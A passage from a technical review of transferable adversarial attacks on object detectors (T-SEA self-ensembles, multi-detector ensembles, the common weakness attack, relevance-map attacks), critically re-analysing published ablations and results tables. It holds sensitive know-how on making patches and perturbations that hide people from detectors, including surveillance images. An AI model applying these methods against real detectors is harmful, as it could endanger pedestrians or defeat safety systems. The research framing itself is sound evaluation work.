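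Suppose a patch works mainly because of one small, intricate motif. Whenever the grey square covers the motif, the detector finds the pedestrian again and the loss rises. The hidden pixels receive no gradient in that update, so the optimiser can only lower the loss by improving the visible ones. Over thousands of updates, this favours patches that still work when any one region is missing. The finished patch is used without the grey square, so all its regions act together, and a target detector that hardly reacts to one region may still react to another.

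Cutout discourages dependence on the middle of the patch about four times as often as dependence on a corner. If the square's size is set relative to the patch, a pixel near the middle is removed in 14.4% of updates (0.9 × 0.16) but a corner pixel in only 3.6%, because the square's centre must lie inside the patch and so can fall on only one side of the corner in each direction.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers a theory of why this kind of randomness might help. The paper argues that both kinds of ghost network produce perturbations with smaller interactions, where an interaction is the difference between the joint effect of changing several pixels and the sum of their separate effects. Cutout should also reduce interactions, since it penalises patches whose parts work only together. But the theory deals with perturbations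 of whole images for classifiers, so it supports cutout only by analogy.

*DePatch* (2024) extends this idea for printed patches, because folds or passing objects may partly cover them. It divides the patch into a grid and blacks out a random share of the blocks in each iteration. With a fixed grid, pixels in the same block would always appear and disappear together and could still come to depend on each other, so the method also shifts the grid's borders at random.

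### What each step contributes

Huang and colleagues added each step separately to an attack with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. They tested each version on the other seven detectors and measured mAP, using each detector's own predictions on the clean INRIA test photographs as ground truth.

| Attack | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Mean of seven targets | Change in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.39 | 48.25 | |
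| With varied photographs | 18.47 | 42.42 | −5.83 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 | −8.85 |
| With cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 | −15.71 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 | −28.66 |

Cutout strengthens the attack most, both on the surrogate, YOLOv5, and on the target detectors. Varying the photographs strengthens the attack on the targets but weakens it on YOLOv5. This is a little surprising, because the YOLOv5 score also comes from photographs that the patch did not see in training. If the augmentation had only reduced overfitting to the training photographs, the attack on YOLOv5 should have improved too. The augmentation may instead have kept the patch from fitting YOLOv5 too closely. Each row reports only one run, so chance could also explain part of the five-point difference.

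The meaning of the individual gains depends on the starting row, whose label doesn't match its scores. The label is almost certainly wrong, and the scores are those of plain AdvPatch. In the comparison of surrogates, the seven individual target scores for AdvPatch on YOLOv5 average 48.25, and the AdvPatch scores for YOLOv2 match those in the test that lists AdvPatch and the enhanced baseline separately.

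It seems unlikely that the single-step rows started from the enhanced baseline and only the first row was copied from the wrong experiment. On YOLOv2, tuning reduced the mean for the targets by 54%. A similar reduction on YOLOv5 would lower 48.25 to about 22. Each step on its own would then have made the attack much worse, raising the mean to 32 or above, while all three together improved it slightly. If tuning had less effect on YOLOv5, such a copying error is more plausible, and it would mean that the table overstates the gain from every step.

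More likely, each step started from plain AdvPatch. If so, the three separate gains are correct, but the last row is not comparable with them. It reports full T-SEA, which also includes the changed learning-rate schedule and the smaller patch, so some unknown part of the 28.66 points comes from this tuning. The separate gains add up to 30.39, which is more than the combined total even with the tuning included, so the steps must overlap with each other or with the tuning. Their ranking holds under both readings as long as all three rows had the same starting point. A correctly measured row for the enhanced baseline would show which reading is correct.

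A later test found a much smaller effect from cutout. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, with a cutout step much like T-SEA's. Removing that step raised the mAP on SSD, the only detector not used in training, from 32.08 to 33.10, a difference of about one point compared with 15.71 in the T-SEA ablation. Perhaps a second surrogate already prevents much of the overfitting that cutout addresses, but the two tests also used different photographs and scoring rules.

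### Five optimisers

The ablation used Adam, T-SEA's default optimiser, which adjusts the step size according to recent gradients. Huang and colleagues also compared AdvPatch and full T-SEA under four other update rules, again with YOLOv5 as the surrogate. SGD moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount. MIM adds a running average of past gradients to BIM, and PGD is similar to BIM but usually starts from a random point.

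| Optimiser | AdvPatch, surrogate | AdvPatch, targets | T-SEA, surrogate | T-SEA, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 13.39 | 48.25 | 1.37 | 19.59 |
| SGD | 20.39 | 55.97 | 1.66 | 15.85 |
| MIM | 11.91 | 33.51 | 1.43 | 15.43 |
| BIM | 8.47 | 32.93 | 1.62 | 19.15 |
| PGD | 13.58 | 38.70 | 1.60 | 18.06 |

T-SEA outperforms AdvPatch with every optimiser, so the improvement does not depend on using Adam. Its results also vary far less with the choice of optimiser. Its means for the targets span about 4 points, compared with 23 for AdvPatch.

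The size of the gain depends on the optimiser, with 40.12 points for SGD but only 13.78 for BIM. Replacing Adam with BIM alone lowers AdvPatch from 48.25 to 32.93, almost the same score as it reaches with Adam and cutout. AdvPatch with Adam is thus a rather weak starting point on this surrogate, and the ablation might have shown smaller gains with BIM. The best versions of the two attacks score 32.93 and 15.43. This difference of 17.5 points is still large, but it is well below the 28.66 in the main comparison and also includes the effect of the tuning.

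*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) later used T-SEA with a similar range of optimisers to test Faster R-CNN detectors, mostly with frozen backbones.

### New photographs

All the scores so far come from INRIA, the dataset that also supplied the training photographs. Huang and colleagues also tested patches trained on INRIA with YOLOv5 on two other datasets. COCO-person has 1,684 COCO photographs of people in settings such as sports grounds, roads and forests. CCTV-person has 559 images of people from surveillance cameras.

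| Photographs | AdvPatch, surrogate | AdvPatch, targets | T-SEA, surrogate | T-SEA, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.39 | 48.25 | 1.37 | 19.59 |
| COCO-person | 45.83 | 52.54 | 37.28 | 38.87 |
| CCTV-person | 38.07 | 34.08 | 38.71 | 19.91 |

T-SEA keeps an advantage of about 14 points on the targets in both new sets, half its advantage on INRIA. The patch left the surrogate, YOLOv5, with almost no correct detections on INRIA (1.37 mAP), but YOLOv5 scores 37 to 39 on the new photographs. Changing the photographs while keeping the detector thus weakened the attack more than changing the detector while keeping the dataset. On COCO-person, the T-SEA patch works nearly as well on the targets as on YOLOv5. Mild crops and colour changes evidently did not make 614 pedestrian photographs representative of people in general.

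On the CCTV images, the T-SEA patch works much better on the targets than on the surrogate. The seven targets include small, less accurate detectors that may lose people easily when anything covers them, so this gap does not necessarily mean that the patch transfers unusually well. Plain grey or white patches would have shown how much of the damage comes from covering alone, but Huang and colleagues report such controls only for INRIA.

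Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result. They also trained both patches on INRIA, with the small version of YOLOv5 as the surrogate, and tested them on COCO and PASCAL VOC. On COCO, T-SEA left SSD with an mAP of 40.06 and Faster R-CNN with 34.41, while AdvPatch left them with 37.47 and 33.57. AdvPatch was also stronger on YOLOv5 itself and in all three comparisons on PASCAL VOC.

The two papers' results are hard to reconcile. Zhu and colleagues average over all classes rather than people alone. They also propose a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune T-SEA carefully. They do not report the patch size relative to the objects, which could matter because T-SEA trains with a smaller patch than AdvPatch. But Huang and colleagues had just as little reason to tune AdvPatch, and their results with other optimisers show that AdvPatch could do much better. T-SEA's advantage on unfamiliar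 photographs remains uncertain until someone without a competing method repeats the comparison.

### Surrogates without residual blocks

ShakeDrop's formula needs a residual block, and several of T-SEA's surrogates have none. YOLOv2 and the VGG16 backbone of SSD pass signals through a plain sequence of layers. Huang and colleagues report full T-SEA results for both, but they don't explain in the paper or the code's README what took ShakeDrop's place.

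They may have left the step out. They could also have multiplied the output of ordinary layers by the same factor, but this would be a much harsher change, because a residual block still passes on its input z when the factor is close to zero, while a plain layer passes on almost nothing. A factor below 0.1 has a probability of 2.5% per layer (½ × 0.05). If each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers had its own independent factor, at least one layer would lose more than nine tenths of its output in about 28% of passes.

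This uncertainty affects the main comparison with earlier attacks, which used YOLOv2 as the surrogate. The 7.43 points that the self-ensemble steps added there after tuning may come from only two of the three steps. ShakeDrop's separate effect is known only for YOLOv5, which has residual blocks. Full T-SEA seems to work without residual blocks, though, since its largest improvement over AdvPatch, 32.32 points, came with SSD as the surrogate.

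Huang and colleagues state that ShakeDrop cannot be applied directly to transformers, although the other two steps can, and they plan to develop a replacement. They do not explain the obstacle. ShakeDrop's formula would fit, since transformer layers also add their output to their input, but such disturbances may disrupt a fixed transformer more. DETR in its usual form also has a ResNet backbone, where ShakeDrop could work as before. The dropout version of ghost networks would be another candidate, since it requires no residual blocks.

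Other researchers have since run T-SEA on a transformer detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) built a collection of 94 patches for testing defences. The collection includes T-SEA patches made with Adam, MIM and PGD on each of eleven detectors, among them RetinaNet, CenterNet and Deformable DETR, a successor of DETR. The paper lists ShakeDrop as one of T-SEA's three steps but does not mention any adaptation for the transformer, so these patches do not show whether varying the detector helps on a transformer.

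Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a real second detector as an additional surrogate instead of ShakeDrop. Their attack keeps the varied photographs and the cutout.

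## Ensembles of several detectors compared with one

An attacker who has several detectors can use them all directly instead of altering one to imitate several. At each step, the attacker runs the same altered image through every detector, calculates a loss for each, and backpropagates a weighted sum of the losses to the pixels. The attacker hopes that a change that works on all of these detectors will also work on one they have never seen.

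### Losses of unequal size

Image classifiers mostly share the cross-entropy loss, so their losses are similar in size. Detectors' training losses differ far more, partly because Faster R-CNN's includes terms for its proposal stage that YOLO lacks. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, found YOLOv3's loss to be nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN. Their attacks are targeted, which means that they lower the training loss for a wrong label chosen in advance. To stop one detector from dominating, they give detector i the weight

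wᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N · Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is its loss and N the number of detectors. The gradients in this example are invented, but the losses have the 60-to-1 ratio.

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Gradient at one pixel | +6 | −0.5 | +5.5 |
| Weight | 0.508 | 30.5 | |
| Weighted loss | 30.5 | 30.5 | 61 |
| Weighted gradient | +3.05 | −15.25 | −12.2 |

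Cai and colleagues use PGD, so only the sign of the summed gradient matters. Without weights, the sign is positive and PGD darkens the pixel, which helps the attack on YOLOv3 but hurts the attack on Faster R-CNN. With weights, PGD brightens the pixel because the sign then depends on relative changes in loss, and one unit of brightness raises YOLOv3's loss by 10% but lowers Faster R-CNN's by half.

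Detectors with equal losses can still have gradients of different sizes. A detector whose loss barely changes when the current image changes slightly contributes little to the combined gradient, even with a large weight.

AdvPatch and T-SEA minimise confidence scores, which lie between 0 and 1 for every detector, so units matter less there. But the patch may still succeed on one detector and fail on another, and published methods disagree about which should then count more. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, favour the detector that the patch fails on. They alternate between updating the patch to lower the weighted loss and updating the weights to raise it:

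min over patches, max over weights: Σ wᵢLᵢ − (c/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

K is the number of detectors, and the weights sum to one. With c = 0, all the weight goes to the detector with the highest loss, and with a very large c the method becomes a plain average. Tan and colleagues set c to 0.1. For two detectors, a gap of 0.1 between the losses is then enough to move all the weight to the one with the higher loss, if the weights converge.

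Zhu and colleagues instead lower each detector's weight in proportion to its loss. Suppose two detectors have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, equal weights, and a step size of 0.1. Tan and colleagues' rule changes the weights to 0.53 and 0.47, while Zhu and colleagues' rule changes them to about 0.47 and 0.53. Their rule is meant to prevent large losses from dominating, which makes sense if the losses are large only because of their units. But if a loss is large because the patch isn't working, the rule gradually reduces the weight of the detector on which the patch most needs to improve.

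Tan and colleagues also trained single-detector patches of the same size on INRIA. Their patch for YOLOv3 alone lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 54.11 points, but the patch trained on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together lowered it by only 41.91. A patch has limited room, so training it against a second detector can weaken it against the first. On an unseen Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the best of their twelve patches was one trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which lowered average precision by 18.55 points. Adding a VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN to those two gave a weaker patch, even though that model is closely related to the target. Tan and colleagues tried at most three surrogates because their computing power was limited.

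### Transfer with and without queries

Cai and colleagues started with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and later added FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD. Their targets were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. They attacked 500 photographs from PASCAL VOC, each with two to six objects, and tried to get one object detected as a class that was absent from the scene. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the chosen class in a box that overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.3. This criterion is stricter than counting any missed or misclassified object as a success.

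After balancing the losses, they adjusted the weights to each target. They computed an attack and ran it on the target, then repeated this with one detector's weight slightly raised or lowered, and kept the weight that gave the lowest loss on the target. Every trial on the target is a query, so results with adjusted weights are not pure transfer. The table shows success rates in percent for perturbations of at most 10 out of 255 levels. The means are calculated from the published scores.

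| Surrogates and weights | Queries | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN alone | none | 74.7 | | 28.7 |
| Pair, equal weights | none | 27.9 | 91.5 | 9.8 |
| Pair, balanced | none | 71.1 | 85.7 | 27.9 |
| Pair, adjusted only | up to 5 | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.2 |
| Pair, balanced and adjusted | up to 5 | 86.0 | 96.9 | 48.7 |
| Five detectors, balanced and adjusted | up to 5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 67.7 |

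Adding YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN with equal weights cut the mean success rate to about a third of what Faster R-CNN achieved alone. Balancing the two restored the rate but didn't improve on Faster R-CNN alone overall, with slightly better results on Libra R-CNN and DETR and slightly worse results on the other three detectors. The pair clearly beat the single surrogate only when the attack used queries. The comparisons of two detectors with five all used queries, so they don't show how much the extra detectors add to pure transfer.

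The balanced pair does better with a larger perturbation limit, averaging 43.0% at 20 levels without queries. Even at that limit, it did worse on three detectors than an earlier attack that used a single surrogate and no queries. The pair reached 41.0% on RetinaNet, 50.4% on Libra R-CNN and 44.8% on FoveaBox, while the earlier attack reached 44.0%, 51.4% and 53.4%. Cai and colleagues took the earlier attack's figures from its own paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

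Their segmentation experiments offer cleaner evidence that more surrogates help, because the models they used had losses of similar size. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Without queries, going from one surrogate to five raised the share of pixels assigned the chosen class from 23% to 36%, averaged over four targets. Twenty queries then raised it to 80%.

Cai and colleagues also made a single perturbation that fooled both detectors and segmentation models. When they used only detectors as surrogates, the attack mostly failed on the segmentation model PSPNet, and when they used only segmentation models, it failed almost completely on RetinaNet. With two detectors and two segmentation models as surrogates, the success rate was 60 to 70% on both measures at a perturbation limit of 10 levels, and more than 80% at 20. These rates again depend on weights adjusted through queries.

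### Common weaknesses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, offer a theory of when an attack on several models should transfer. For each model i, let pᵢ be the nearest altered image at which the attack loss reaches a minimum. The slope is zero there, so the loss at some other image x is approximately

Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

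The matrix Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how steeply it curves upwards around pᵢ. Chen and colleagues argue that there is little left to gain in the first term, because a network's local minima tend to be about equally good. For the second, they derive a bound on the average over all models:

E[(x − p)ᵀ H (x − p)] ≤ E[‖H‖] · E[‖x − p‖²]

A good attack should therefore find a point where the loss is flat (small ‖H‖) and which is close to every model's minimum (small ‖x − p‖). Such a point is called a common weakness. In one dimension, with a curvature of 1 and a distance of 2, the loss is ½ × 1 × 2² = 2 above its minimum. Halving the curvature reduces this to 1, while halving the distance instead reduces it to 0.5.

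The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models. It also averages over all models, while an attacker can measure only the surrogates. Chen and colleagues show how to get from the surrogates to all models in a simplified case, where the models' minima follow a normal distribution and the surrogates are a random sample. Publicly available detectors are hardly a random sample, which is also a problem for T-SEA's bound.

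The common weakness attack (CWA) starts each update with a small step that weakens the attack on the whole ensemble. It then takes one small step against each surrogate in turn and uses the total movement as the update. Starting from this weaker point favours flat regions. Taking the surrogates in turn favours changes on which their gradients agree, since each gradient is computed after the steps against the earlier surrogates. CWA also scales every surrogate's gradient to the same length, which removes the problem of unequal losses.

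The measured effect on agreement is small. In tests on image classifiers, the mean cosine similarity between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models rose from 0.024 to 0.032, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Attack success rose much more, so either small differences in direction greatly affect success, or flatness and other features of the method account for most of the gain.

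The benefit of searching for agreement depends on the surrogates. With six classifiers, including one transformer, the search raised the momentum attack's success on the transformer ViT-B by nearly 30 percentage points. With only four ResNets as surrogates, it lowered success on ViT-B from 52.9% to 48.8%. The weaknesses that four ResNets share may be specific to ResNets. A self-ensemble is even more exposed to this problem because it uses a single network.

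### Can a self-ensemble replace several detectors?

Huang and colleagues justify T-SEA on the grounds that training on several models takes more computing resources and that suitable models are hard to find. Limited resources did restrict Tan and colleagues to three detectors, but computing time need not grow in proportion to the number of detectors. On one graphics card, Cai and colleagues needed about half a second per query with two surrogates and one second with five. The scarcity of models is a weaker argument for everyday objects, since Cai and colleagues took all ten of their detectors from a single public toolbox, than for specialised tasks such as detecting defects or tumours, where few trained models are public.

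Chen and colleagues write that self-ensembled surrogates are usually less effective than real ones. Their test on detectors allows a rough check of this claim because it follows the settings of T-SEA's enhanced baseline, including the detector weights, image size and method of pasting the patch. Chen also worked on T-SEA. The next table combines mAP scores from both papers. Its last column, calculated from these scores, covers the six detectors that were not used as surrogates in any row: YOLOv2, YOLOv4, the small versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and SSD.

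| Method | Surrogates | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Mean of six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced baseline | YOLOv3 | 12.35 | 69.21 | 54.9 |
| Enhanced baseline | YOLOv5 | 34.17 | 7.98 | 41.1 |
| Plain average | YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | 8.08 | 19.21 | 37.4 |
| CWA | YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 12.4 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 58.02 | 37.3 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 16.77 | 1.37 | 20.1 |

Training the baseline YOLOv5 patch on YOLOv3 as well, and averaging the two losses, lowers the mean by less than 4 points. T-SEA's self-ensemble steps lower it by 21 points without a second detector. A self-ensemble can therefore do better than a plain average over two detectors, at least when both are versions of YOLO, though CWA does better than either method.

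It is less clear that CWA's lead comes from the second detector. Its patch is also far stronger on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 than the baseline patches trained on each of them alone, which suggests that CWA is simply a better optimiser. Training a CWA patch on a single detector would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

They attribute the weak result of plain averaging to YOLOv5's greater vulnerability. Because the averaged patch looks like the one trained on YOLOv5, they suspect that it relies almost entirely on that detector. However, the averaged patch is less effective on YOLOv5 than the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone (19.21 against 7.98), but more effective on YOLOv3 than the patch trained on YOLOv3 alone (8.08 against 12.35). If one detector dominated, it was therefore more likely YOLOv3.

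The choice of surrogate can matter more than the number. On the five targets that T-SEA and CWA share, T-SEA trained on YOLOv2 alone averages 10.6, compared with 13.6 for CWA with two surrogates. Even the enhanced baseline on YOLOv2, without any self-ensemble step, scores 18.2 on these targets, less than half the plain average's 39.7. An attacker who cannot query the target doesn't know in advance which surrogate will work well, which is a practical reason to use several.

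Chen and colleagues' baseline also helps interpret the mislabelled first row of T-SEA's ablation on YOLOv5. It averages 40.1 over all seven targets, against 48.25 for AdvPatch, so tuning contributed only about 8 of the 28.66 points that T-SEA gained on this surrogate, and the self-ensemble steps contributed roughly 20. The small effect of tuning makes it more plausible that the single-step rows started from the enhanced baseline. If they did, cutout alone gained about 8 points, ShakeDrop alone gained less than 1, and varying the photographs made the attack slightly worse.

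Chen and colleagues' lowest score, an average mAP of 4.69 over eight detectors, says nothing about transfer, because they used all eight as surrogates.

Huang and colleagues compare T-SEA only with other single-detector attacks, at equal patch area, and Chen and colleagues do not include T-SEA's self-ensemble steps in their detector test. Neither paper matches computing time between attacks that use one detector and attacks that use several. The difference could be large, because CWA with two surrogates calculates four detector gradients per update, while T-SEA calculates one. A fair test would give both methods the same patch area and number of gradient calculations, and repeat the comparison with several choices of surrogate.

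## Attacking the relevance map that detectors share

Self-ensembles and model ensembles change the surrogate but still aim to lower a detector's scores or raise its training loss. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (RAD) changes the objective. Sizhe Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the common weakness attack) start from the idea that well-trained detectors of different designs rely on similar regions of an image. They compute an attention map for the surrogate's detections, which they call a relevance map, and alter the image until the map loses its structure. If other detectors rely on the same regions, this should disrupt their maps and detections too. The first version of the paper appeared in 2020 and the final one in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022.

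The evidence for the shared map consists largely of example images, such as the one of a stop sign. It would count against the hypothesis if the maps looked alike only because the mapping method picks out edges and textures, regardless of how each detector uses them. It would also count against it if an attack on the class scores transferred equally well under the same conditions, or if transfer depended heavily on the choice of surrogate, which it should not if all detectors share the map. Finding that a target's map collapses along with its detections would prove little, because the map is computed starting from the detector's outputs, so any attack that removes the detections leaves it nothing to explain.

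A relevance map also shows which pixels a detector relies on, but not which features it responds to in them. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, replaced the backgrounds of photographs and found that the detection model relied on the pixels inside the bounding box and hardly on the background. This fits the hypothesis, but two detectors can both rely on the pixels of a stop sign while one responds to its colour and the other to its outline.

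### Tracing a score back to the pixels

RAD computes its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP assigns some relevance to an output of the network and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Gradient-based attention maps instead use the slope of the score, which measures how it would respond to a small change. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give this rule for layers whose values cannot be negative:

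Rₙ = Σₘ [aₙ w⁺ₙₘ / Σₖ aₖ w⁺ₖₘ] Rₘ

Here aₙ is the activation of unit n, and w⁺ₙₘ is the weight connecting it to unit m in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose unit m has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs with activations of 3 and 1, both with a weight of 0.5. They contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. An input with a negative weight would receive no relevance. A longer formula covers layers that can have negative values, including the pixel layer. Both formulas preserve total relevance, so the relevance of all pixels adds up to the relevance at the output.

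In its original form, LRP starts from the score of one class and ignores the others. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) argues that the resulting maps are not specific to the class. Iwana and colleagues therefore give the other classes negative relevance. If the chosen class has probability yₜ, its starting relevance is yₜ(1 − yₜ), and that of every other class n is −yₜyₙ. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the first class chosen, these are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, which sum to zero. In one of their examples, a map for "spider web" leaves out the spider almost entirely.

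### From one score to many boxes

A detector reports many boxes, and an attack on the map of a single one would leave the others alone. Chen and colleagues extend the formula to a set T of m chosen outputs. An output in T starts with yₙ(1 − yₙ), and an output outside T starts with

−(1/m) yₙ Σ yₜ, summed over all t in T

With two chosen outputs and one other, the calculation looks like this:

| Output | Score | Calculation | Starting relevance |
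|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Chosen | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0.3 | −½ × 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.6) | −0.225 |

The scores can add up to more than one because they may belong to different boxes. The less certain of the two chosen detections gets more than twice as much relevance as the other, and a detection with a score of 0.99 would get only 0.0099. The map therefore emphasises less certain boxes, although an attacker mainly wants to remove the confident ones.

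The starting values now add up to 0.105. With a single chosen output, the formula is the same as that of Iwana and colleagues, whose values always sum to zero over the classes of one softmax. The total can differ from zero when several outputs are chosen, and this affects how far the map depends on the detector's decision.

### The attack loop

RAD runs for ten iterations. In each one, the surrogate processes the current image, and RAD selects the 20 outputs with the highest confidence. It computes their joint relevance map and the map's gradient with respect to the pixels, averages this gradient over progressively darker copies of the image (the scale-invariant method), and updates the image. Like AdvPatch, RAD therefore reselects the outputs to suppress at each iteration.

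The choice of 20 outputs doesn't matter much. Chen and colleagues also tried 10 outputs, 30 outputs, and all outputs above a confidence threshold, for which they tested three values. Each target's mAP varied by at most 0.7 points across the six settings.

The published formula does not specify how to reduce the whole map to the single number that a gradient requires. A plain sum of the pixels is unlikely, because LRP preserves the total, so the sum would equal the starting relevance and depend only on the output scores. In the example above, minimising it would push the score of 0.9 upwards, because y(1 − y) shrinks as y approaches 1. Counting only positive relevance, as Iwana and colleagues do in their maps, would avoid this problem.

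The update moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient g:

x_new = clip(x − 2g / mean|g|)

Clipping keeps every pixel within 16 levels of its original value on the 0–255 scale. If four pixels have gradients of 0.002, −0.001, 0 and 0.001, their mean absolute gradient is 0.001, so they change by −4, +2, 0 and −2 levels. A rule that used only the sign of the gradient would change the first, second and fourth pixels by the same amount. RAD thus concentrates the change on the pixels that affect the map most. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) points out that the limit of 16 is rather large.

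### Class, position or size

The chosen outputs can be class scores or the numbers that set a box's position or size. Chen and colleagues compared these three options on YOLOv3 before adding the scale averaging. The means in this table and the next are calculated from their scores for eight target detectors.

| Outputs attacked | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Mean of eight targets |
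|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 33.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| Box size | 14.7 | 31.9 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Box position | 6.4 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| Class score | 1.2 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 25.0 |

Attacking box size worked no better than adding random noise to the resized images. The noise lowered RetinaNet to 31.2 and Faster R-CNN to 31.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that class scores work best because detectors usually contain a network first trained for classification. Another likely reason is that a "person" score means much the same in every detector, whereas YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN predict box sizes relative to their own anchors. But the attacks on size and position were also weaker on YOLOv3 itself, so poorer transfer explains only part of the difference.

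### Results on COCO

The main test uses all 5,000 images of the COCO 2017 validation set, with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. YOLOv3's own mAP falls from 33.4 to 0.7. The eight targets include Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN with an outline for each object; three "cascade" detectors, which refine their boxes in several stages; and EfficientDet, a newer one-stage detector. The mAP columns use the strict COCO metric. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how much full RAD lowers scores on that metric and at the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5.

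| Target | Clean | RAD without scale averaging | Full RAD | Fall | Fall at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 50.2% | 45.7% |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 58.2% | 53.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 51.2% | 46.5% |
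| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 49.3% | 43.3% |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 39.9 | 35.0 | 35.1% | 30.4% |

RAD more than halved the mAP of six of the eight targets, not all eight as the abstract claims. Hybrid Task Cascade fell short of that by a fraction of a point, but EfficientDet kept almost two thirds of its mAP. The introduction's wording, "nearly halving", is more accurate. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, RAD more than halved the scores of only three targets, while at 0.75 it did so for all except EfficientDet. The attack therefore removes fewer objects than the headline figures suggest, and the remaining boxes fit their objects less well.

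Part of the fall in scores is unrelated to the attack's design, because Chen and colleagues shrink the images to 416 pixels on the long side, which already makes detection harder. Their noise control uses images of this size and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9 levels. RAD's perturbation is smaller on average, with a root mean square of about 6.5 levels. Compared with the scores on the noisy images, RAD still lowers the score of Faster R-CNN by 46% and that of RetinaNet by 48%, which is a large effect for an attack that used neither detector.

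### Where the improvement comes from

The older DAG attack, which lowers class probabilities directly, left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 23.4 and RetinaNet with 22.8. Full RAD left them 6.4 and 6.5 points lower than DAG did, but without scale averaging the difference was only 2.9 points on both. More than half of the improvement might therefore come from the averaging, which works with almost any attack, rather than from the relevance map.

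Whether this is the right way to divide the gain depends on whether DAG used the same averaging, which the appendix leaves unclear. Chen and colleagues write that they replaced DAG's update rule with their own because the original produced very small perturbations, which would have made the comparison unfair. The equation they cite includes the scale-averaged gradient, so on a literal reading DAG used the averaging too, and the whole lead of about 6.5 points comes from other differences. But their reason concerns only the size of the perturbation, so they may have meant only the step that rescales the gradient. An early version of the paper treated the averaging as optional.

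Neither reading isolates the effect of the map, because the version of DAG tested also differs in attacking 3,000 boxes instead of 20 outputs. A cleaner control would lower the same 20 class scores directly, with the same rescaling and averaging. DAG is also a fairly weak baseline, since an attack trained on paintings, with the image classifier InceptionV3 as its surrogate, matched or beat it on most targets without using any detector.

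Chen and colleagues also tested two other ways of averaging gradients that had helped against classifiers:

| Update method | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Mean of eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1.2 | 25.0 |
| Diverse input | 1.0 | 24.8 |
| Translation-invariant | 2.4 | 25.7 |
| Scale-invariant | 0.7 | 21.1 |

Only the scale-invariant method gave a substantial overall improvement, strengthening the attack on every target. Diverse input changed almost nothing. In this test it shrinks the image to 0.9 times its size and pads it with white, which probably adds little variety because detectors already learn to find objects of many sizes anywhere in the image. The translation-invariant method helped on SSD but weakened the attack on the other seven targets and on YOLOv3 itself, and its blurring may remove fine detail that a RAD perturbation depends on. Methods that improve transfer between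 classifiers therefore need separate testing on detectors.

### How much do detectors share?

The choice of surrogate strongly affects how well RAD transfers, though it should matter little if detectors really share the map. Six detectors served as targets in all three of Chen and colleagues' tests with different surrogates. Their mean mAP is 43.2 on clean images and falls to 22.0 when RAD uses YOLOv3 as the surrogate, but only to 30.7 with RetinaNet and 31.5 with Mask R-CNN. With either of the latter two, RAD leaves Faster R-CNN with a higher score (25.7 and 26.5, respectively) than the 23.4 reported for DAG.

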